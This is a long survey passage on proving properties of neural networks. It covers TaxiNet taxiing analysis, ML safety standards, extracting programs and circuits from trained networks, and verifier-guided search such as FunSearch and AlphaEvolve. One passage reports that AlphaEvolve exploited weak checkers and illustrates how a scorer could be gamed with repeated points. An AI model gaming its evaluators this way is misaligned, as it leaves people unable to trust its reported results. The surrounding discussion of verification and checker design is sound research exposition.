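The most thoroughly documented attempt to connect an image network to a property of a whole vehicle concerns TaxiNet. This network is part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It has 24 layers and uses a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. A controller then steers left, right or straight on, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture. Boeing specified that the aircraft must never be more than 8 m from the line or turn more than 35° away from it.

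Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the kind of backward calculation done by hand in the braking example. Their algorithm starts from the forbidden states and a simplified model of the controller and the aircraft, assumes that the network's estimates could be arbitrarily wrong, and works out which estimates would be safe in each situation. One version has nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the line and points more than 11.66° to the right, three of the nine are acceptable. One is correct, and the other two are wrong about either the position or the heading but are harmless because the controller turns left in response to all three.

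This is a real specification for the network, and nobody had to describe a taxiway in pixels to get it. But Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network always meet this specification, because the network is complex and nobody can precisely model the camera and the changing conditions. They suggest using the specification to train and test the network.

They also derived a monitor that checks only the sequence of estimates and accepts only safe sequences, without knowing the aircraft's real position. This is possible because the model fixes the starting position and the effect of every command, so the commands determine the position. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the model describes the aircraft's motion. If the real aircraft slid away from its computed position on a slippery surface, the monitor could not detect it.

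### Replacing the camera with a table of probabilities

A companion study calculates how often errors would happen instead of trying to prove that they never do. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network in the model with a table of probabilities. They divided the aircraft's possible positions into five bands and its headings into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures with known true values, and counted its answers. The counts for heading were as follows:

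| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network has a 67.5% chance of reading its heading correctly and a 30.4% chance of reporting that it points left. Overall, the network classifies the heading correctly in 70% of the pictures and the position correctly in 62%. It recognises a left heading far more reliably than a right one, which Păsăreanu and colleagues think may be due to the camera's placement.

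Two steps of the resulting model can be worked out by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. The published probabilities give a 27% chance that the controller wrongly turns right, usually because the network has classified the heading as left. If it does, the aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right. The next pair of estimates has a 3.7% chance of making the controller turn right again, which takes the aircraft past 35°. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 1% that the aircraft breaks the heading rule this way within two steps. The corresponding path to the left adds almost nothing, because the network is so good at recognising left headings.

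A program called PRISM, which computes exact probabilities for models of this type, does the same over every path and for many more steps. One calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. A larger network would have its own table, but the calculation would take no more work because it uses only the table.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a guard that rejects pictures the network is likely to get wrong. They used a separate set of 5,554 pictures to extract rules of the form "if these neurons have values in these ranges, the estimate is wrong by more than 1 m or 5°". The rules rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 pictures. On the rest, the network's accuracy rose to 66% for position and 76% for heading, and the same two-step calculation gives a risk of about 0.4% instead of 1%.

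When the guard rejects a picture, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of rejections in a row. With ten attempts, the modelled chance of stopping is about three in 100 million for each reading. This assumes that each new picture has an independent 18% chance of rejection. Pictures taken moments apart in the same fog would probably be rejected together, so the system might stop much more often than the model predicts.

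PRISM's answer is a proof that takes the table as given, but the table comes from testing. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that this requires the pictures to be a representative sample and conditions not to change over time. To account for the limited number of pictures, they used a second program that computes ranges instead of single probabilities, but it could not handle a horizon of more than four steps within a two-hour limit.

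Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* how much the assumed conditions matter. They divided Boeing's pictures into bright and dark and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then built a separate table for each group and calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the line over two stretches of 20 steps, given at least a 90% probability that it started on the line and pointing straight ahead.

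| Lighting in the two stretches | Highest probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all pictures mixed together | 30.7% |

The mixed table gives a risk ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Every figure follows correctly from the data, so the error comes entirely from the researchers' choice of pictures to represent the world.

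Watson and colleagues can limit the total risk even when nobody knows in advance how the lighting will change. They look for a set of starting conditions from which every stretch, bright or dark, has an error probability of at most ε. If the aircraft does not fail, it must also finish each stretch within that set. The risk over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If ε is 5%, the risk over ten stretches could be as high as 40%. This limit holds for any order of bright and dark stretches, but not for snow, because nobody supplied pictures of it.

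### The dispute over models of the world

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, two critics of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for provably safe AI, think the central weakness of proofs about the physical world is the models they rely on. They object that nobody has a model of the situations people worry about that is accurate enough for a proof's conclusion to hold in reality. Better provers would not help, because they would not supply the missing knowledge of the world.

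Omohundro replies that coarse constraints are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, without a detailed model. The braking example gives this some support. If a mechanical limiter holds a vehicle to 1.5 m/s, a slow walking pace, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 0.94 m, and a simple proximity sensor can trigger the brakes without recognising anything. The proof still uses a model, but it has only a few quantities, such as speed and braking force, which engineers can measure and leave a wide margin for.

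However, a vehicle limited to walking pace is impractical on a main road. At 15 m/s, something must identify what is 26 m ahead, so a speed limit can no longer replace perception. The limit can still rule out a crash at 30 m/s whatever the network outputs, so Omohundro's answer is convincing where people can prevent the harm by restricting something simple, such as speed, energy or access. It does not meet the objection for harms that a system can avoid only by interpreting a complicated scene correctly. TaxiNet's results in the dark suggest that a model of perception can be badly wrong even for a task as narrow as following a painted line.

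Some researchers now account for the gap between model and world in their methods. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution and aims to check the calculated guarantee against the conditions of deployment. Such a check could show that the model is wrong, for example because a taxiway is darker than the pictures in the table. But it tests only samples, so passing it would not prove the model correct.

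### How safety standards treat learned components

Cars with learned components are already on the road, so regulators and manufacturers cannot wait for this dispute to end. ISO 26262, the standard that Salay and colleagues examined in 2017, assumes that developers fully specify the behaviour of every component and then check each design stage against the previous one. A training set cannot replace that specification because it is necessarily incomplete. Salay and colleagues also found that about 40% of the 34 techniques the standard lists for individual software components do not apply to learned components. One example is a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no meaning for a network's weights.

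They recommended treating tasks differently according to whether anyone can specify them. The standard could require conventional programming where a full specification is possible. For perception, it should no longer require complete specifications, but should call for partial ones, documented requirements for the training data, and protection against errors, such as two recognisers trained on different data whose disagreement signals a possible fault. They advised against using a single network for everything from camera input to steering, because an assessor would then have no separate parts to examine.

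The first edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers cars that use AI in safety-related functions. It extends ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken, such as a network that misses a pedestrian in the dark. The document states that it cannot give detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. Each project must instead build an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence from data, tests, safety analysis and monitoring after release. ISO already lists the document as due for revision, and in March 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements, as a preliminary project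 for a full international standard.

Aviation regulators have moved more cautiously. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications address AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

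SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, have a joint committee drafting the aviation industry's own standard for machine learning. The committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains why the existing rules do not fit. In conventional aircraft software, people write the design and can trace each piece of code back to something the aircraft needs to do. Training produces a design that people cannot directly understand or trace in this way. The draft therefore sets requirements for the learned component's performance, the quality of its data and the process of developing it. The committee writes that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

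Because performance figures are weaker evidence than a traceable design, the committee limits where developers may rely on them. The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude functions above assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, so it won't cover learned components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

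## Recovering programs from trained networks

Converting a trained network into an ordinary program could let engineers trace the learned component back to its requirements. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to learn with networks but run ordinary programs instead depends on this step. Researchers have tried it on networks that keep a single number in memory and on language models with 3 billion parameters. So far, the exact recoveries have come only from the small networks.

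### From a network to Python

A team that includes Tegmark automated the whole conversion for small networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, call their method MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. If xᵢ is the item at step i, hᵢ the hidden state and yᵢ the output, then

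hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where f and g are small neural networks. MIPS has four steps.

1. *Train the smallest network that does the task.* MIPS searches over the size of the hidden state and the width and depth of f and g, and trains five networks of each size it tries. It looks for the smallest size at which one of them answers a test batch of 65,536 examples perfectly.
2. *Simplify the weights.* A network that stores two numbers u and v behaves exactly like one that stores u + v and u − v, provided the later weights undo the mixing. Training picks one of these equivalent versions more or less at random. MIPS changes the coordinates so that the stored numbers affect one another as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
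3. *Turn the hidden states into bits or integers.* MIPS records the hidden states that occur on the training examples and looks for a pattern in their positions. If a one-number state only takes values such as 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values encode the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. *Find formulas for f and g.* Both functions are now look-up tables from integers or bits to integers or bits. For bits, MIPS writes several correct formulas and keeps the shortest. For integers it tries a linear formula, and if that fails it searches through all formulas of up to six symbols, a technique physicists also use on experimental data. It puts the results into a Python loop.

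In the journal version, Michaud and colleagues say they aim to turn AI models into programs that people can formally verify. They acknowledge that many people think this is unattainable for powerful systems.

### Binary addition in full

One task is to add two ten-digit binary numbers. The network receives one column at a time, starting from the right, and outputs one digit of the sum at each step. The smallest successful network has a hidden state of two numbers, so each state is a point in a plane. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of these points and found four tight clusters.

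Four clusters can encode two bits. There are 24 ways to match the clusters to the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11, and MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. With that labelling, one bit (a) is the digit the network outputs and the other (b) is the carry. If c and d are the digits in the current column, the look-up table depends only on how many of b, c and d are 1:

| Number of ones among b, c and d | New output digit a | New carry b |
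|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS condensed the table into two formulas. The new a is b XOR c XOR d, which is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and the new b is 1 when b + c + d > 1. To add 3 and 1, written 011 and 001, the program starts in the right-hand column with two ones and no carry, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The middle column has one 1 plus the carry, which again gives 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column has only the carry and gives 1, so the result is 100, or 4. The network learned this method without being given it. It is the way children learn to add at school, carried out in binary, and engineers call it a ripple-carry adder.

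Michaud and colleagues then translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in prover. They added the statement to prove, that the output equals ordinary binary addition, and intermediate statements about what the carry must be after each column. Dafny verified all of them.

In a 2023 talk Tegmark said that the proof covers "any numbers whatsoever", but the published code requires both inputs to have exactly ten binary digits and discards a carry out of the last column. A computer could try all 2²⁰ (about a million) such pairs. Adding column by column works at any length, so someone could extend the proof to longer numbers by induction. The proof also covers only the translation of the Python program, and nobody proved that the network gives the same answers, although this matters little if the program replaces the network.

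### Thirty-two tasks out of 62

Michaud and colleagues applied MIPS to 62 tasks on short lists of bits or integers and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. They counted a task as solved if the resulting program was 100% accurate. MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Both solved 19 of the tasks, only MIPS solved 13, only GPT-4 Turbo solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. The tasks that only MIPS solved include binary addition, the parity of all bits so far, and a falling object's position under gravity.

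The two methods had very different information. GPT-4 Turbo received a pair of ten-item lists and had three attempts to guess the rule, while each network trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 examples per step. Language models have also become far better at programming since that comparison. Michaud and colleagues said at the time that their benchmark could never show that MIPS was better than language models, only that MIPS could solve some tasks that one of them failed.

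MIPS failed in two main ways. On some tasks, such as computing the difference between two absolute values, the hidden states nearly formed a clean grid, but noise put a few wrong integers into the look-up table. No short formula then fitted the whole table. A person can see the intended formula in such a table, but a search for an exact match cannot find it. On other tasks, such as finding the most frequent digit so far, the network kept information in continuous variables, while MIPS assumes that a network has only a limited number of separate states.

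A correct program may still be hard to read. Bitwise AND, which outputs 1 only when both input bits are 1, needs just one operation. The MIPS program for this task keeps two bits from the previous step that don't affect the answer, and updates one of them with a six-clause formula. The program is correct on every input, but someone who saw only the code might take a while to recognise what it computes.

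Michaud and colleagues wrote the task list by hand, concentrating on tasks whose known algorithms use functions that these networks learn easily, and discarded any task on which training did not reach 100% accuracy. The success rate of 32 out of 62 therefore applies to tasks with short, familiar algorithms that the network had already learned perfectly. They hope that MIPS could discover entirely new algorithms, but they do not report one.

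### Proving accuracy from an explanation

A second approach keeps the network and uses an explanation of how it works to prove how often it is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained 151 of them, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

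The goal is to prove that a network's accuracy, with every input equally likely, is at least some number b. The proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a particular calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is a record of running that calculation on one network's weights, which gives b. This record makes up almost all of the proof's length, so a calculation that needs less arithmetic gives a shorter proof.

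The simplest way to calculate the network's exact accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. This requires no understanding of the network, but the amount of computation grows 64-fold with each additional number in the input.

To find something shorter, Gross and colleagues examined the transformers' parameters. Each of these transformers has a single attention head, a component that gives every position in the input a weight and passes on a weighted average of the information there. They found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and hardly takes their order into account. It then copies what it has attended to into the output. A number five below the largest gets only about 1/480 of the largest number's weight, so the head nearly always copies the largest number.

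Each piece of this explanation allows the proof to skip some cases. Because the head outputs a weighted average, the scores for a mixed input such as (30, 50, 40, 20) are no worse than the worst scores for simpler inputs that have the same largest and last numbers and only one other value, such as (30, 50, 30, 20) and (40, 50, 40, 20). So if the network is right on all the relevant simpler inputs, it is right on the mixed one. Since the order barely matters, the proof can assume the least favourable order instead of checking each one. Since numbers far below the largest get so little weight, the proof can treat each of them as the most harmful one.

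| Calculation | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it proves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers together, and bound parts of the network separately | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for numbers that affect two parts at once | About 2 million | 34.9% |

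The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantees fall because a proof has to assume the worst case for anything its explanation leaves out.

### How unexplained remainders loosen a bound

The guarantee in the last row of the table is loose for the same reason as the first bound on the ReLU network with two hidden units. When one input number affects two parts of a network, a proof that uses the worst value of each part separately can combine values that never occur together, and so count correct answers as possibly wrong.

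Gross and colleagues' correction moves the portion that depends on the shared number from one part into the other, so that both use the same value. It works well if what remains hardly varies, and they knew from their explanation which parts of the network hardly vary. The correction doubled the accuracy they could prove with about the same amount of computation. They also compared proofs of the same length across networks, and got tighter bounds for networks in which the size of a number accounted for more of the attention pattern.

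Errors can also accumulate along a chain of calculations. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the product is very close to a simple pattern, with a main component about 600 times larger than the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the resulting error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. In a network of 20 steps, an error of up to 10% at each step could in the worst case multiply a value by 6.7, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice.

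Avoiding the problem would require explaining why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation that people could understand. This would be a version of Marr's Type 2 problem inside the network, with many small interactions that cannot be summarized. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would mean giving up strict proof. Their networks have a single layer and lack the other main component of a language model, so there were relatively few errors to combine.

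### Programs in place of attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to recover programs from the attention heads of four real language models. They recorded which earlier words each head gives weight to in simple children's stories. They then gave summaries of these records to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it for Python functions that predict the weights from the text alone. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head, for about $150.

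Agreement between a head and a program is the sum of the smaller of their two weights at each position, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a program gives 0.5 to each, the agreement is 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or 54%. With the best program in the library for each head, average agreement was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It was lower for BERT, which reads text in both directions.

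However, for 96% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, a program written for another head fitted better than the one written for that head. Hayes and colleagues take this as evidence that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. Many of GPT-2's heads give most of their weight to the first word regardless of the text, so one simple program can match a lot of them. The result also means that the language model usually did not find the best available description of the head it was shown.

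A stricter test is to run the language model with programs in place of the heads. Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads, starting with those that the programs matched best. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. The choice of program mattered, since inserting programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% after only 5–10% of the heads had been replaced.

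Deleting the same heads was sometimes just as good as replacing them with programs. In TinyLlama, there was no visible difference in perplexity between the two methods until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. On question-answering tests, GPT-2 did about equally well with either method up to roughly half its heads. A program's close match to a head therefore means little if the head contributes almost nothing. Programs had a clearer advantage over deletion for heads that the model needed, but they also matched those heads less closely.

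These programs determine only which tokens a head attends to. The learned weights still determine what information the head takes from those tokens and how the rest of the model uses it. Hayes and colleagues describe programs as formally verifiable, but nobody has stated what an attention head in a language model is supposed to do. The programs can therefore be checked only against the head itself, which they do not match exactly.

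### A proved circuit in a rebuilt model

One can demand exact agreement for a much narrower behaviour. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied how models choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, matching the one that opened it. A related task is to choose between square and curly closing brackets. Somani aimed to find a *circuit*, a small set of a network's components and connections that produces the behaviour, and to have a solver prove statements about it.

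Somani began with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters, with 128 possible inputs for each task. A solver proved that circuits with three connections for quotes and six for brackets follow the matching rule on every input. It also proved that irrelevant content does not affect the choice, that every connection is needed for at least one input, and that small changes to the numbers just before the output do not change the choice.

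This did not work directly on a model the size of GPT-2. Bracket circuits that were exact on the prompts used to find them were right on 247 of 256 new prompts in the first attempt and 255 in the second. The only one that was right on all new prompts kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. A quote circuit with 17 connections was wrong on one prompt in 512. Both tasks follow the same rule, "copy the type of the opening mark", so the difference must come from how the model happened to spread the work over its parts, which can be many even when the rule is simple.

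Somani therefore removed layers that solvers handle badly, which barely reduced how well the model predicts text, and replaced two attention heads with short programs. After retraining, the modified model correctly closed all 1,280 quotations in a fixed list of prompts. The programs were readable and gave the right answer, but removing both did not change the model's decisions.

The original model had the same redundancy. Without those two heads it was still right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because other components could also produce the correct answer, and retraining had extended this to the remaining 24. Somani then froze everything except the weights inside the program heads, so that training could not strengthen the other components. The final circuit runs through one early layer and one program, and a solver proved all four properties for the 1,280 prompts in about a minute. Without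 the two programs, the final model still answers 98% of the prompts correctly.

The proof covers the rebuilt model, and Somani does not claim that the original worked this way. A computer could also check the 1,280 decisions by running them, so the proof mainly adds the guarantee about small internal changes. In a separate experiment on a quotation circuit from earlier research, the solver found an error that examples had missed. A short program matched the circuit on every example in the data but gave the wrong mark for an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark.

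### Circuits that match the whole network nearby

Researchers usually find circuits by deleting components and testing whether the output changes much on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the samples with a proof. The method combines the circuit and the full network into one larger network that gives both the same input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every image in a small neighbourhood. If it succeeds, the deleted component stays out and the search moves on to the next one.

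They applied both methods to small image networks, searching for a circuit in each of 100 batches of pictures.

| Pictures | Average circuit size, samples / proof | Sample-based circuits that match throughout the neighbourhood | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 / 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 / 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
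| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 / 29.6 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Taxiways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 / 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sample-based search took less than a third of a second, but most of its circuits stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the picture. This is a serious problem if a circuit is used as an explanation, because it may describe the network only at the tested points. The circuits found with proofs all match the network throughout the neighbourhood, and they are only slightly larger.

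Removing components one at a time can also leave unnecessary ones behind. Suppose a circuit has three parts that output p, q and q, and combines them with XOR. The two q's cancel, so the result is always p. Removing only one of the parts that output q breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions under which the one-at-a-time search cannot end with such a leftover group.

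These proofs use the full network as the specification, so a faithful circuit reproduces the network's mistakes, just as the smaller network g copied f's mistakes.

### Learned rules for graphs of any size

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) give proofs of correctness for the learned network itself. They trained small networks, each with at most 12 hidden units, on rules about families and graphs, such as "x has a father" or "one can get from x to y in at most six steps". The training examples contained 10 to 40 people or points, but the proofs cover any finite number.

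Their program gets from numbers to a rule by dividing all possible inputs into cases and bounding the network's output in each. In one network, the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. A non-negative output means "true", so the network computes exactly "there is a y who is the father of x". A second procedure checks whether the recovered rule is logically equivalent to the intended one. These proofs, like many about ordinary networks, assume exact arithmetic.

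This succeeded in 96 of 140 training attempts. One network for the six-step rule had learned to look for a route of up to two steps followed by one of up to four, while the intended rule had the route of up to four steps first. The procedure proved that the two rules are equivalent.

Another 12 networks made no errors in testing but had no proof, and at least two were wrong. They were supposed to detect points with exactly one or exactly two outgoing arrows, but had also learned to require that some point in the graph was not red. Hara and Watanabe found this error by reading the extracted formulas, then built all-red graphs on which the networks fail.

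### Whether any of these tasks lacked a specification

People could already write the correct rule for addition, for the largest of four numbers, for matching quotation marks and for having a father. Hara and Watanabe say that in their main experiment the checking program "already holds the target rule". The networks had to learn an implementation from examples, but nobody had to discover what counted as correct.

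Such tasks are a practical choice because judging an extraction method requires knowing what it should have extracted. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, so they test their method on networks built from known programs.

Only the language models and some of the image networks perform tasks that have no written definition of a correct answer. For these, Hayes and colleagues measured agreement with attention heads, and Hadad and colleagues proved agreement with a network. Neither result shows that an answer is correct. The successful proofs refute the idea of a total ceiling on verification, since they show that learned solutions can meet complete specifications. They don't help verify that a network has correctly recognized a dog in a picture.

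A smaller experiment by Hara and Watanabe shows what can happen when the checker has only part of the rule. They trained tiny networks either to reverse every arrow in a graph or to make every arrow two-way. One checker had only a partial specification: adding an arrow to the input must never remove one from the output, and in the two-way task the output must be symmetric. A network that never outputs any arrows satisfies this specification. After further training on the checker's counterexamples, all 20 networks provably met the partial specification, but 12 of them computed the wrong rule. Another checker only compared the networks' answers with the correct ones on eight small graphs, without proving anything. It accepted 17 networks, two of which were wrong.

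## Searching for solutions that a program can check

For many mathematical problems, nobody knows a good way to find an answer, but a short program can check one. A trained model can propose answers by a process that nobody understands, and the program accepts or rejects each one. The model's output is a list, a formula or a program that people can inspect, so nobody has to extract anything from its weights.

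### Cap sets

A *cap set* is a set of points with no three on a line. In dimension n, each point is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In two dimensions there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set because no three of them add up to multiples of 3 in both positions. Adding (2,2) would complete a line, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3). Each of the other four points would also complete a line, and no cap set in two dimensions has more than four points.

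In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ ways of choosing some of them, far too many to try. But checking a proposed set is easy. Any two points lie on a line with exactly one other point, so for each of the 512 × 511 ÷ 2 = 130,816 pairs in a set of 512 points, a program only has to confirm that the third point on the line is not in the set. The problem has a written relation R and a quick way to check answers, but no known method for finding the largest sets.

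### FunSearch

In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues published FunSearch, a system that looks for such cap sets by writing programs. Their employer, Google DeepMind (2023), described FunSearch's results as the first discoveries made with large language models on open problems in the mathematical sciences.

1. People write the fixed part of a Python program. It goes through all the points in order of priority and adds each point that does not complete a line with two points already chosen. The only missing piece is the function that gives each point its priority, which at first returns 0 for every point.
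2. FunSearch takes two earlier versions of this function, puts them into a prompt in order of score, and has a language model write another version.
3. An evaluator runs the new version. It discards programs that crash or take too long and scores the others by the size of the cap set they produce.
4. The new version joins a database of several separate populations. From time to time FunSearch deletes the weaker half of the populations and restarts them from the best programs in the others, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

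In searches of around a million proposals, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. The evaluator establishes that these 512 points are a cap set, and its check would be just as reliable if the language model had guessed at random. Proving that 512 is the maximum would require showing that no larger set is a cap set, which the evaluator does not do.

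Reading the programs was also useful. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ for some constant C when n is very large, and mathematicians can bound C from below by constructing related objects called admissible sets. FunSearch produced a program that constructs one of these in 12 dimensions. The researchers noticed that the code divided the 12 coordinates into four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged, a symmetry nobody had told the system to look for. They then searched only for sets with this symmetry, which let them work in larger dimensions, and raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202. A bare list of points would have passed the same check, but the pattern would have been harder to spot.

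The evaluator's guarantee is weaker when the goal is a method that people will use on new cases. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch to write rules for packing items into bins as the items arrive. A program can easily check that a packing fits. But the claim that the new rules need fewer bins than the standard ones comes from tests on sample lists of items, so it may not hold for lists with a different distribution of items.

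A search can also exploit flaws in the checker. In 2025 Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, on 67 mathematical problems. *AI and Math State of the Art*, an overview of the field, notes that AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in most cases and improved on several, but was also very good at finding exploits in weak checkers. For example, if a cap-set checker counted the entries in a list without testing whether they were different, a list that repeated the same four points a thousand times would get an excellent score.

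### Multiplying matrices

Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices normally takes eight multiplications of their entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the top right entry of the answer is af + bh. Strassen's method obtains it from two products:

a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

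The scheme reuses both products in other entries, so it needs fewer multiplications. Finding such a scheme is hard, but checking one only requires multiplying out the brackets. Large matrices can be divided into four blocks and multiplied in the same way, which reduces the number of operations for n-by-n matrices from about n³ to about n^2.81.

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, turned the search for these schemes into a single-player game. Each move removes one product from the remaining calculation, and the game ends when nothing is left, so every finished game is a correct scheme. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, it found a scheme with 47 multiplications, while applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found one with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Some reports called this the first improvement since 1969, although Abraham Waksman's 1970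 method needs only 46. Unlike AlphaEvolve's scheme, Waksman's method assumes that xy = yx, which generally fails when x and y are blocks of a larger matrix.

Applying the 48-multiplication method recursively to blocks of larger n × n matrices takes about n^2.79 multiplications. Theorists already had much lower exponents from other methods. The smallest exponent that any method can approach, written ω, cannot be below 2 because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected ω to be exactly 2, and by 2026 theorists had proved that it is less than 2.3712.

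In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof established that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, used one of its ideas to build an explicit algorithm. The idea is a way of getting several polynomial products from fewer multiplications. Let A be a polynomial in z with two coefficients, and let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be single numbers. Then

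A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) = AP₁ − z²AP₃.

The two terms with P₂ cancel. Of the terms that remain, AP₁ only contains the powers 1 and z, and z²AP₃ only z² and z³, so both can be read off directly. Subtracting AP₁ from the first product then gives AP₂. Two multiplications have produced three products, but this saves nothing yet because the polynomials in brackets are longer. With more polynomials, a gap opens between the two remaining terms, and part of another product fits into it. In this way c multiplications give c + 2 useful results. Pass shows that repeating the trick in many variables leads to any exponent above

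(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, which beats the earlier record, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The algorithm is useless in practice because the constant factors are enormous.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the bound to every field (a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). They also proved that these ingredients cannot give a bound below 9/4, which left open whether another method could. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that no method can, so ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument. It assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and uses that algorithm to repeatedly compress a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually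 the network would be smaller than another theorem allows, which is a contradiction.

### What Lean checked

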